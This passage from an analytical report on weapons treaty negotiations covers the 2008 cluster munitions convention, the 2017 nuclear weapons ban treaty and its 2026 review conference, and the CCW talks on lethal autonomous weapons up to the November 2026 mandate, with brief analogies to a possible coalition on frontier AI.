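Article 2 of the finished convention defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It exempts munitions that release only smoke or flares, those made exclusively for air defense, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. Any other weapon of this kind is exempt only if it meets all five of these conditions:

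- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it does not explode;
- each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs out.

A bomblet with a self-destruct fuse is therefore still illegal if it cannot find a target or if its shell carries too many bomblets. The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish Bonus, artillery shells that each release two submunitions to search for armored vehicles, remain legal. O'Ceallaigh told the delegates that the definition covered every cluster munition ever used in war. The Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaigners' alliance, had opposed the exemption but accepted that the exempt weapons lacked the same wide-area effects and left fewer unexploded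 remnants.

Venezuela objected that no evidence ruled out that a munition could meet all five criteria and still be indiscriminate. This objection was harder to answer because the criteria describe a weapon's design, and governments do not have to show how it performs in combat. The opponents settled for the possibility of revisiting the definition at later review conferences.

### Article 21 and the American alliance

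The second bargain concerned states that would not join. Article 1 forbids parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the convention prohibits. The treaty also requires parties to punish violations under their own criminal law. Britain, Canada, Denmark, Japan and other American allies feared that their soldiers could be prosecuted for joining operations in which American forces used cluster munitions. Australia noted that states outside the treaty would keep producing and using the weapons for some time, including in missions that the UN Security Council had authorized.

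The Cluster Munition Coalition replied that the draft did not prohibit mere participation in joint operations. Parties to the mine ban had dealt with the same worry through national declarations and laws, as Canada did when it ratified. Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela did not want an article on joint operations. Argentina pointed out that the allies had first asked for protection from the clause on assistance, but the new wording referred to the whole of Article 1.

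Christine Schraner, a Swiss ambassador, wrote the compromise, which became Article 21. Its first two paragraphs require parties to encourage other states to join, to tell them about the parties' own obligations, and to make their best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions. The third lets parties and their soldiers engage in military cooperation and operations with non-parties that might do things the convention forbids. The fourth still bars a party from making, stockpiling, transferring or using cluster munitions itself, and from expressly requesting their use where it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions.

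The treaty forbids a British officer under fire who calls for American air support to ask for cluster bombs if the choice of weapon is Britain's alone. If the American pilot chooses the weapon, the officer may ask for support, and Britain does not break the treaty even if the pilot drops cluster bombs. The Coalition called the article "the only stain on the Convention" because it did not clearly ban intentional assistance. Norway answered that no loopholes remained.

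An earlier version of Article 21 mentioned states that host foreign forces, and the Coalition objected that this would let American stockpiles stay on allied soil. The final text does not mention hosting, so governments have disagreed about whether the treaty forbids such stockpiles. Zambia said for the record that it understood the article not to allow indefinite stockpiling or transit.

It is hard to say whether Article 21 was necessary. Twenty-three of NATO's 32 members are now parties, including Britain, France and Germany, but most NATO members had also joined the mine ban, which has no such article. Estonia and Finland negotiated in Dublin but never joined, even with Article 21 in the treaty. The article probably mattered most to governments such as Australia, Canada and Japan, whose officials repeatedly called it essential and whose parliaments had to approve criminal penalties. Many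 members of a coalition on frontier AI would depend on American cloud services and military systems, so they would probably ask for a similar clause.

### The package of May 28

Germany, Slovakia and Switzerland also wanted a transition period in which parties could keep using banned weapons. Sweden argued that this would let more states join. More than 50 states opposed the transition period, enough to defeat it in a vote. Austria said that it would create two tiers of parties, and that the governments asking for it had already recognized that these weapons caused unacceptable harm to civilians. Germany reported that opinions divided mainly between states that had cluster munitions and states that did not.

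On the morning of May 28, O'Ceallaigh presented a complete text, allowed no amendments, and asked the delegates to judge it as a package. The text included MacKay's exemption and Schraner's article, which many African and Latin American governments disliked, but not the transition period the European holders had requested. Delegates had been divided between requiring 20 and 40 ratifications for entry into force, so he set the number at 30.

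Two of the main holders had already begun to give up their cluster munitions. France had announced two days earlier that it was withdrawing a rocket that made up more than 80 percent of its stock. On May 28 Britain's prime minister, Gordon Brown, withdrew all British cluster munitions from service. That afternoon and evening, one delegation after another accepted the package. The Netherlands said that it was not entirely happy but that "the unhappiness had been equitably distributed". The plenary agreed to the text in a five-minute session at eight o'clock and formally adopted it by acclamation on May 30.

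The convention gives parties eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear contaminated land, and both deadlines can be extended. It also requires them to provide victims with medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, and to help them take part in social and economic life. It allows no reservations. Although the talks took place outside the UN, the UN Secretary-General agreed to be the treaty's depositary, the official who receives signatures and ratifications.

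### The weaker protocol in Geneva

The states that went to Oslo also kept working through the CCW. Their declaration promised to pursue the subject in "all relevant fora", and in Dublin the European Union said that its members would take part in the parallel CCW talks in Geneva. The CCW's parties had agreed in November 2007 to negotiate on cluster munitions, a year after refusing to do so. The United States, which had opposed such talks in 2006, now supported them. The prospect of a ban written without them probably helped persuade states that held cluster munitions to negotiate.

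The talks lasted four years and ended at the CCW's next review conference, in Geneva in November 2011. The draft protocol considered there would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones that had a safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism, and continued using others for up to 12 years. The draft would have allowed many of the weapons that the Dublin convention banned outright.

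The United States was the protocol's strongest advocate, and China, India, Israel and Russia were also prepared to negotiate limits in the CCW. The American delegation argued that states unable to join the ban held 85 to 90 percent of the world's stocks, so only an agreement acceptable to them could cover most of the weapons. By its count, the protocol would have outlawed more than two million American cluster munitions, containing over 100 million submunitions. Some parties to the ban, including France, thought partial limits on the countries with large stocks were better than none.

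The opponents, whose leaders included Austria, Mexico and Norway, replied that weapons made before 1980 were reaching the end of their useful life and that their owners would have had to scrap them anyway. They objected more strongly that the protocol would have permitted the use of newer cluster munitions, so a government that used them could have cited a recent treaty in its defense. The ICRC warned that states would for the first time be adopting a humanitarian law treaty that protected civilians less than one already in force. Parties to the ban also had a legal reason for concern, since Article 21 obliged them to discourage the use of cluster munitions.

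On November 25, Costa Rica told the conference on behalf of 50 states that there was no consensus on the text, and the talks ended without a protocol. Supporters of the ban had stopped a weaker protocol by relying on the same consensus rule that opponents of a cluster munitions protocol had used to prevent negotiations in 2006.

The American argument about numbers was sound but incomplete. The large military powers do accept limits negotiated in the CCW, as they did in its amended mine protocol. But the two million American munitions were the older part of the stock, and no government holding the weapons could be sure that its legislature would ratify the new protocol. The case against that protocol depended on the assumption that the stigma created by the ban would restrain states that had not joined it. If it did not, the opponents had given up real but modest limits on the largest arsenals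 in return for a clearer rule.

### Entry into force and membership

Ninety-four states signed the convention in Oslo in December 2008, and it entered into force on August 1, 2010, 26 months after its adoption. By 2022 its parties had destroyed 99 percent of the stocks they had declared, almost 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 178 million submunitions, according to Human Rights Watch.

The convention has 112 parties and 12 other signatories, according to Mines Action Canada, a campaign group. The newest party is Vanuatu, whose membership took effect on March 1, 2026, according to the Pacific news agency PINA. Lithuania left in March 2025. Humanity & Inclusion (2026), an aid organization that works with victims, lists 18 states, none of them parties, that produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to do so, among them China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States.

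## The nuclear weapons ban, negotiated without the nuclear powers

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans nuclear weapons completely for the states that join it. Its supporters borrowed much from the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, including the humanitarian argument and a willingness to proceed without the main holders of the weapon. Canada and Norway had held their own conferences in those campaigns, but the TPNW's supporters won a majority in the General Assembly, which called a negotiating conference in New York open to every UN member. The conference adopted the treaty in July 2017. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026).

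### Three conferences and a working group

In 2010 the parties to the NPT, including the five recognized nuclear powers, expressed deep concern at the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway took up that language and invited governments to Oslo in March 2013 to discuss what a nuclear explosion would do to people, hospitals, food supplies and the climate. Mexico held a second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria a third in Vienna that December. Attendance rose from 127 states to 146 and then 158.

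The conferences heard scientists, aid workers and survivors but did not negotiate a text. The chair in Oslo concluded that probably no state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency after a nuclear detonation. The five recognized nuclear powers stayed away from Oslo and Nayarit, although India and Pakistan attended. The United States and Britain came to Vienna, where Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons. More than 120 governments later endorsed the pledge.

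In late 2015 the General Assembly set up a working group, open to all states, to discuss legal measures for nuclear disarmament. It met in Geneva in 2016 without any of the nuclear-armed states. Allies of the United States argued for gradual steps, while most other participants wanted a ban. At the last session Australia asked for a vote on the group's report, and the group adopted it, recommending that the Assembly call a conference in 2017.

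Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the effort to turn the recommendation into a mandate. The United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against the mandate and stay out of any talks, and most of them did both.

| Date | Body and decision | In favor | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 19, 2016 | Working group recommends a conference | 68 | 22 | 13 |
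| October 27, 2016 | First Committee approves the mandate | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| December 23, 2016 | General Assembly adopts the mandate | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| July 7, 2017 | Conference adopts the treaty | 122 | 1 | 1 |

In October, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against the mandate, while China, India and Pakistan abstained and North Korea voted in favor. All nine nuclear-armed states then boycotted the conference.

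In its resolution, the Assembly convened the conference to negotiate a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons, "leading towards their total ...". The conference would follow the Assembly's rules of procedure unless participants agreed otherwise, so no single state could block the text.

### The boycott

The negotiations opened on March 27, 2017. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, stood outside the General Assembly hall that morning with her British and French colleagues and diplomats from about 20 other countries to explain why they were boycotting the talks. She asked whether anyone believed that North Korea would agree to a ban. Japan attended the opening to announce that it would not take part.

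The Netherlands was the only NATO member to join the negotiations, largely because its parliament had pressed the government to take part. It cast the only vote against the treaty, arguing that the text conflicted with its NATO obligations, lacked adequate verification and could weaken the NPT. Singapore abstained.

The vote of 122 to 1 therefore exaggerates how far governments agreed. The organizers of the Ottawa and Oslo processes had admitted as full participants only states that endorsed their aims. The General Assembly couldn't do that, but the opponents' refusal to attend had much the same effect. They could not have defeated the treaty by attending, because under a two-thirds rule the 38 states that opposed the mandate in October would have needed at least 62 votes to block the 123 that supported it. But they could have pressed for exceptions, argued over definitions and used up time.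 Without them, the conference finished in about four weeks of meetings, held in March and from June 15 to July 7.

The president of the conference, the Costa Rican ambassador Elayne Whyte Gómez, circulated the first draft in May. The ICRC also took part, as did the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), an alliance of non-governmental groups that won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

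### What the treaty bans

Under Article 1, each party promises never, under any circumstances, to:

- develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons;
- transfer them, or control over them, to anyone, or receive either;
- use them or threaten to use them;
- help, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty bans, or seek such help;
- allow another state to station or deploy nuclear weapons on its territory.

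Delegations disagreed over whether to ban threats to use nuclear weapons. Some thought the ban unnecessary because the UN Charter already forbids threats of force, while others wanted it because nuclear deterrence depends on a threat. The conference included the ban but left out explicit bans on financing nuclear weapons and on letting them pass through a party's waters or airspace, which Cuba and several other states had wanted. Austria argued that governments could not verify a ban on transit.

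The treaty has no equivalent of Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention, which protects soldiers who fight alongside allies that use the weapon. The governments most likely to ask for such a clause boycotted the talks. A party may still belong to a military alliance with a nuclear power, as the Philippines and Thailand do with the United States, but it may not help prepare for the use of nuclear weapons. For most NATO members, that would mean leaving the alliance's nuclear planning.

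### How a nuclear-armed state could join

Article 4 sets out two routes. Under the first, a state destroys its weapons before joining. It must cooperate with an international authority that verifies it has irreversibly eliminated its nuclear program, and it must accept IAEA inspections to show that it is not diverting nuclear material from civilian use. South Africa roughly followed this route long before the treaty existed. Jiji Press' *Chair of Nuke Ban Treaty Review Demands Political Leadership* recounts that the country secretly built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and announced this in 1993.

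A state can also join while it still has nuclear weapons. It must take them off operational status immediately and, within 60 days, submit a plan with a timetable for destroying them. The treaty left the deadline for destruction to the parties, which set it at ten years, with extensions of up to five more, at their first meeting in Vienna in June 2022. A party that hosts another country's nuclear weapons must have them removed within 90 days.

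The treaty does not name the authority that would check the destruction of nuclear weapons, or describe how it would work. According to *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (Kawasaki, 2026), a Japanese campaigner's preview of the Review Conference, the parties must designate one and are still discussing which institution and technology to use.

Opponents have good grounds for calling the treaty's verification provisions weak. The Chemical Weapons Convention came with an inspectorate and detailed rules because the states with the largest stocks helped write it. Verifying that a warhead has been dismantled without revealing how to build one is also a hard technical problem, and only nuclear-armed states have firsthand knowledge of it. Supporters answer that it made little sense to design inspections in 2017 for countries that refused to discuss them, and that a joining state could negotiate the details.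 That is a reasonable defense of leaving the details until later, but a government considering disarmament still cannot tell whether inspectors could catch a rival that cheats. A coalition that wrote limits on frontier AI without the United States or China would face a similar difficulty, because it would be designing inspections for companies whose governments had not helped write the rules.

### Whether there was a legal gap

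Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, but no general treaty banned nuclear ones. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The NPT forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons and requires all its parties to negotiate on disarmament, but sets no deadline. Supporters of the ban called the missing prohibition a legal gap and wanted to close it even if the nuclear powers did not join.

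The nuclear powers replied that no gap existed, since the NPT already governed the subject, and that a ban binding states without nuclear weapons would only repeat promises those states had made in 1968. That is true of the ban on acquiring the weapons but not of the ban on stationing them. The NPT's drafters had deliberately said nothing about American-controlled warheads on allied soil, whereas the TPNW makes it illegal for a party to host them. Joining would therefore be a change for Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, where analysts believe the United States keeps bombs. None of the five has joined, so the ban on hosting binds only states that were not hosting American warheads.

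The treaty also requires parties to help people under their jurisdiction harmed by nuclear use or testing, and to clean up contaminated land. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "very unique feature" (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026). The requirement reflects who took part in the 2017 negotiations. Pacific island states and Kazakhstan, where other governments had tested hundreds of weapons, had the same vote as every other state, and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki addressed the conference.

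The arrangement puts the main duty on the countries that suffered the tests, because the countries that carried them out are not parties. Kazakhstan and Kiribati are trying to spread the cost through an international trust fund, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference*. By September 2026 the parties had a draft outline for the fund but had not set it up.

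### Arsenals and deterrence

Opponents point out that no government has given up a warhead because of the treaty. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American and Russian, Geo News reported. Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, told the Review Conference that the total is likely to rise.

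When the conference adopted the treaty, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. They argued that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and northern Asia for more than 70 years, and that the ban did nothing about the threats, such as North Korea's program, that made deterrence necessary. Their supporters add that campaigners can lobby parliaments and banks in London or Berlin but can do little in Beijing or Pyongyang, so a ban might disarm only one side.

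Supporters expect the treaty to make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did with poison gas, and to work slowly through voters, banks and allied governments. They do not claim that it can force anyone to disarm. They also reject the claim that deterrence keeps countries safe. In March 2025 the parties declared that deterrence depends on the existence of a nuclear risk that threatens everyone's survival, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025), an account sympathetic to the campaign. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the Review Conference, told Jiji Press that relying on an ally's nuclear weapons increases the risk that they will spread.

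The comparison with poison gas supports the ban less than it seems, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons before the convention banning them was finished, and neither country saw those weapons as essential to its survival. The supporters' case against deterrence is stronger, because a single failure could kill millions of people and decades of peace cannot rule one out. Still, a government that shares this fear may reasonably doubt that it would be safer if its allies disarmed and its enemies did not.

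### The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Critics also say that the ban harms the NPT, the bargain in which most states gave up the bomb in return for civilian nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament. They give three main reasons:

- The ban could give a discontented government somewhere else to go, since it could leave the NPT and still claim to reject nuclear weapons.
- Article 18 of the ban preserves a party's duties under earlier agreements only where they are "consistent with the Treaty", which seems to rank the ban above the NPT.
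- The ban does not require the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The agency developed it after discovering that Iraq had run a secret weapons program while under ordinary inspections.

Supporters answer that the ban carries out the disarmament duty in the NPT's Article VI. The ban's preamble calls the NPT a cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation. On the ban's Article 18, they argue that a state without nuclear weapons can obey both treaties, because both forbid it to acquire them. The two would conflict only if the NPT gave its five nuclear powers a permanent right to their arsenals, a claim that is hard to defend given Article VI.

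The criticism of the ban's inspection rules is partly right. The negotiators could have made the Additional Protocol compulsory but chose not to, which gave cautious governments such as the Netherlands an easy objection. However, the NPT does not require the protocol either, and the ban adds to the NPT's requirements by obliging each party to keep at least the inspection agreements it had in force in January 2021.

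So far there is little evidence that the ban has harmed the NPT. No party to the ban has left the NPT. The NPT review conference of 2015 failed before the ban existed, and Russia blocked the 2022 document over the war in Ukraine. Accounts of the 2026 failure differ, and Geo News reported at the time that its exact cause was not yet known. The fourth revised draft of the 2026 document still mentioned the ban (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*), but Inter Press Service found that the draft referred to it only briefly and that delegates seldom acknowledged it. The ban does not seem to have been a central issue at the conference. Its parties have kept its relationship with the NPT under review. The agenda of their 2025 meeting had separate items on how the ban complements existing treaties and on its parties' security concerns (United Nations, 2025).

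### Membership and the first Review Conference

The treaty needed 50 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. Honduras supplied the 50th in October 2020, and the treaty took effect on January 22, 2021. By the end of November 2026 it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN news story. Together they make up just over half the world's countries, but growth has slowed. The treaty had 73 parties in March 2025 and gained only two in the next 20 months.

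At least 47 of the 122 states that voted for the text have not become parties. Switzerland decided in 2018 not to join for the time being. Sweden decided in 2019 not to sign, and it has since joined NATO. Austria, Ireland and Malta are parties, but most European Union members belong to NATO and regard the ban as incompatible with the alliance's nuclear policy. Some American allies used to attend meetings of the parties as observers. Germany went to the first two but not the third, in 2025.

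The first Review Conference met in New York from November 30 to December 4, 2026. Its main task was to assess progress on the Vienna Action Plan, 50 actions the parties adopted in 2022, and to agree on priorities for the next five years. VietnamPlus's *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that participants broadly supported a mechanism for verifying disarmament, help for victims and efforts to win more members. They also raised the growing use of AI in systems that control nuclear weapons.

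The parties were due to adopt a political declaration on the last day. Mabhongo, the president, told reporters on December 3 that the declaration would restate the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and cover help for test victims, a stronger role for scientists and the nuclear risks that AI creates, according to Bích Hồng's *Chủ tịch Hội nghị TPNW cảnh báo rủi ro*, published by a Vietnamese newspaper. On December 4 ICAN was still advertising a live broadcast of the final morning's session on its website and had not announced an outcome. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the parties adopted the declaration in that form or took a binding decision on verification or the trust fund.

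Non-parties could attend the conference as observers, but Asagiri (2026) reported in *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* that Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attacks, had decided not to.

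## Autonomous weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A drone whose pilot picks the target by remote control is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no AI, as Anews explains. Treaty supporters worry that whoever activates such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. The CCW's parties have discussed the subject since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on it, without deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

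### Ten years of mandates

The parties held three meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. Their Fifth Review Conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party can join the group, which works by consensus, and the parties have renewed its mandate several times. Its task has changed, as the official texts of 2021 and 2023 show (United Nations, 2022; UNODA).

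| Year | Task of the expert group |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Build on the three earlier meetings |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by 2028 and recommend its legal form |

Campaigners were suspicious of the 2023 mandate, which ran until 2026. That October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC had jointly called for a treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), a statement from the main campaign coalition, argued that governments had chosen a long mandate to keep the General Assembly from working on the issue. The Assembly still adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3, and officials from 96 countries attended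 its first meeting on the subject in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

### What the experts agreed

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. He combined the proposals into one draft, the "rolling text", and revised it as the talks went on. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. It also stated that no part was final until the group had agreed on all of it.

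On September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus. The agreed elements include a description of the weapons and a statement that international humanitarian law applies to them. Under these elements, humans must exercise control and judgment so that the use of the weapons complies with the law, and they cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine. The elements also list measures to reduce risks, such as bias in the systems.

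Many delegations said at a preparatory meeting the following week that they regretted what the group had removed, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript that is not an official record. Ireland and Norway regretted the loss of language on keeping the weapons reliable, predictable and traceable. Norway also wanted a requirement for human authorization when a weapon's mission or targets change significantly. Brazil complained that the group had weakened the prohibitions. Austria blamed major last-minute changes by a few delegations, which it did not name. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, named the United States and Russia, reporting that their delegations had spent about 15 hours amending the text and had removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

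In August, the ICRC (2026) asked governments to keep everything in the draft and add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. After the session, it said the report mostly repeated general rules of humanitarian law and gave little guidance to the people who build or use the weapons, but it still considered the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. The United States was much more satisfied and praised the group for agreeing on a description of the weapons after years of failure.

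### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the Seventh Review Conference open treaty negotiations, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. They wanted to finish within a year, RBC-Ukraine reported. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots made the same demand in a joint appeal, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States had suggested five years, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026), which draws on AFP's reporting.

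The conference opened in Geneva on November 16 and stalled before noon. Russia blocked the agenda because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Russia accused the EU of irresponsible behavior, according to Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU* (2026). Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia had raised the same objection to observers at the parties' annual meeting in 2023, and delegates had to hold that entire meeting informally and negotiate its outcome behind closed doors, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* describes.

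The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, moved the talks into private consultations, which shut out campaigners and several states that had not joined the CCW. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at him in protest, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting. Anews reported that the dispute over procedure also kept the parties from reviewing how governments were applying the existing protocols, which disappointed the UN's disarmament chief.

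The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", Thöni told reporters, so the parties used a weaker verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the verb as "develop", while AP quotes it as "elaborate", which was already in the 2021 mandate. The new mandate goes further because the group is now to produce an instrument instead of measures or elements.

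### Who objected, and to what

News reports differ on how many governments resisted a treaty. On the last scheduled day, a diplomat told AFP that only one delegation still actively opposed starting negotiations. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, which about 100 countries supported. The Guardian also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement.

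These accounts are compatible if they cover two separate issues, starting negotiations and accepting a binding result. By the end, Russia was nearly alone in refusing to start negotiations, but several other military powers also did not want to commit to a binding result. The American delegation said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but would not commit to a treaty.

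The opponents had given their reasons at the September meeting:

- Russia said that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that the weapons could make war less harmful, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.
- The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies, with a mandate of several years and subgroups on legal and technical questions.
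- India warned against stigmatizing new technology and suggested that governments exchange information on how they apply the agreed elements.
- Israel stressed that the group's report did not prejudge what kind of instrument should follow.

The Guardian's list probably makes France and Germany look more opposed than they were. In September France said it could support a mandate to negotiate but would accept a different one if consensus required it. Germany called for a "meaningful instrument" without saying whether it should be binding.

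China's position is less clear. The Guardian counted China among the governments that supported or were open to a new protocol, but in September China had asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. In October it abstained on the First Committee resolution calling for negotiations, as did Iran. *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, quotes a French researcher who describes China's policy as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

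That resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had voted against the Assembly's 2024 resolution.

However, the 163 governments that voted for the resolution do not necessarily all want a treaty. The resolution called for negotiations on an instrument, and closer to 100 states asked for binding rules in Geneva. At least 35 of the 163 are outside the CCW, which has 128 parties, so they had no say in the Geneva decision.

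### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons have one encouraging precedent in the CCW. In October 1995, at their first review conference, the parties adopted by consensus a protocol on blinding lasers. It forbids them to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Some armies were developing these weapons but had not come to depend on them, so the parties could ban them before they spread. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy shortly before the conference.

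Governments gave up little by accepting the protocol. It does not cover blinding as a side effect of lawful uses of lasers, so armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances, guide bombs or disable enemy sensors. The ban was also fairly easy to define, because it depended on a single effect that the designers intended.

Autonomy is a much harder subject for a treaty than blinding lasers were. Engineers can add it to many kinds of weapons, and the expert group needed about ten years to agree even on a description. Armies also expect a large advantage from it, and campaigners say that forces have already used such weapons in Ukraine. The United States came to support the laser ban in 1995, but by October 2026 it was voting against negotiations on autonomous weapons.

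The CCW's record since the 1990s is also discouraging. The Guardian reported that the CCW had adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which overlooks a 2003 protocol on unexploded weapons that did not ban any weapon. According to a United Nations record, Austria's delegate noted in 2006 that five years of work on mines other than anti-personnel mines had ended without a protocol. A proposed protocol on cluster munitions also failed in 2011.

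### Four ways to get a treaty

The first option is to stay with the expert group, which will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a legal form. Turning its text into a protocol would again need consensus, so Russia or the United States could still block it.

Treaty supporters could also try to outvote the opponents inside the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a party can send the UN Secretary-General a proposal for a new protocol, and he must ask all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, he calls a negotiating conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts a majority at 65 parties and counts 66 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, but some of the 66 may not want to use a procedure that overrides Russia. The majority would also decide only whether to hold the conference, and the states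 taking part might still insist on adopting a text by consensus. Panama suggested in September that the parties explore Article 8, and said that a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore mentioned it.

The third option is a mandate from the General Assembly, like the one for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. This would give a vote to the more than 60 UN members outside the CCW. Supporters could probably win such a mandate, given the 163 votes in October, though some governments might withdraw their support if it specified a binding treaty.

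Finally, a few governments could start a coalition process. After the CCW's review conference failed to agree on negotiations in 2021, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, compared the situation to the one that led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. A campaigner quoted in HotNews' *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat* expected countries such as New Zealand or Austria to begin talks outside the UN. Five years later, both were still asking for negotiations inside the CCW. Norway announced its own conference at the CCW in 2006, but the reports from Geneva in November 2026 do not mention any government doing the same.

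Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued in Geneva that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. That is about how long the Oslo Process took, from its first conference to the adoption of its text.

### Whether to stay

The main argument for keeping the talks in the Convention is that a treaty needs the countries that build the weapons. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding treaty could hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities did not join it. Even South Africa, which wanted treaty negotiations, warned against moving them elsewhere. The September report gives this argument some support. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted a text that calls for human control and judgment, and they probably would not have done so in a coalition process.

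But accepting a non-binding text is much easier than accepting a treaty. Russia said in September that its position on regulation had not changed, and the United States opposed a binding mandate two months later. The main military powers joined the CCW's amended landmine protocol, but it let them keep their mines. Staying in the CCW may therefore lead to a text that the military powers accept only because it does not bind them. Governments starting talks on frontier AI would face a similar choice when deciding whether to let the United States and China veto the mandate.

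Those who want to move the talks to another forum reply that the military powers use the consensus rule to delay. Human Rights Watch has accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly blocking proposals for a treaty. The evidence is strongest against Russia, which twice disrupted meetings by objecting to observers. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled the talks in November and had not acted in good faith, while the American delegation had looked for a text everyone could accept. Russia and India also oppose moving the subject to other forums. That is consistent with wanting to avoid a treaty but doesn't prove it, because South Africa and South Korea took the same view.

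Each mandate from 2021 on has still brought the group a little closer to a finished instrument. But consensus has required supporters of a treaty to accept both delays and concessions. In September they accepted a text without several of the safeguards they considered most important, and in November they did not get the negotiations they had hoped to base on it.

How much supporters of a treaty would lose by negotiating outside the Convention depends less on Russia, which seems unlikely to accept a binding treaty anywhere, than on countries such as Britain, France, Germany and Japan. All four took part in the Dublin talks on cluster munitions and accepted the result, although some owned the weapons. If they stayed away this time, a coalition treaty would cover few of the countries developing autonomous weapons. A proposal under Article 8 would show where they stand, because the Secretary-General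 would ask each party to respond, and governments with doubts about a treaty could no longer leave it to Russia to object.

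## Regional conventions and forum shifting in cybercrime and AI

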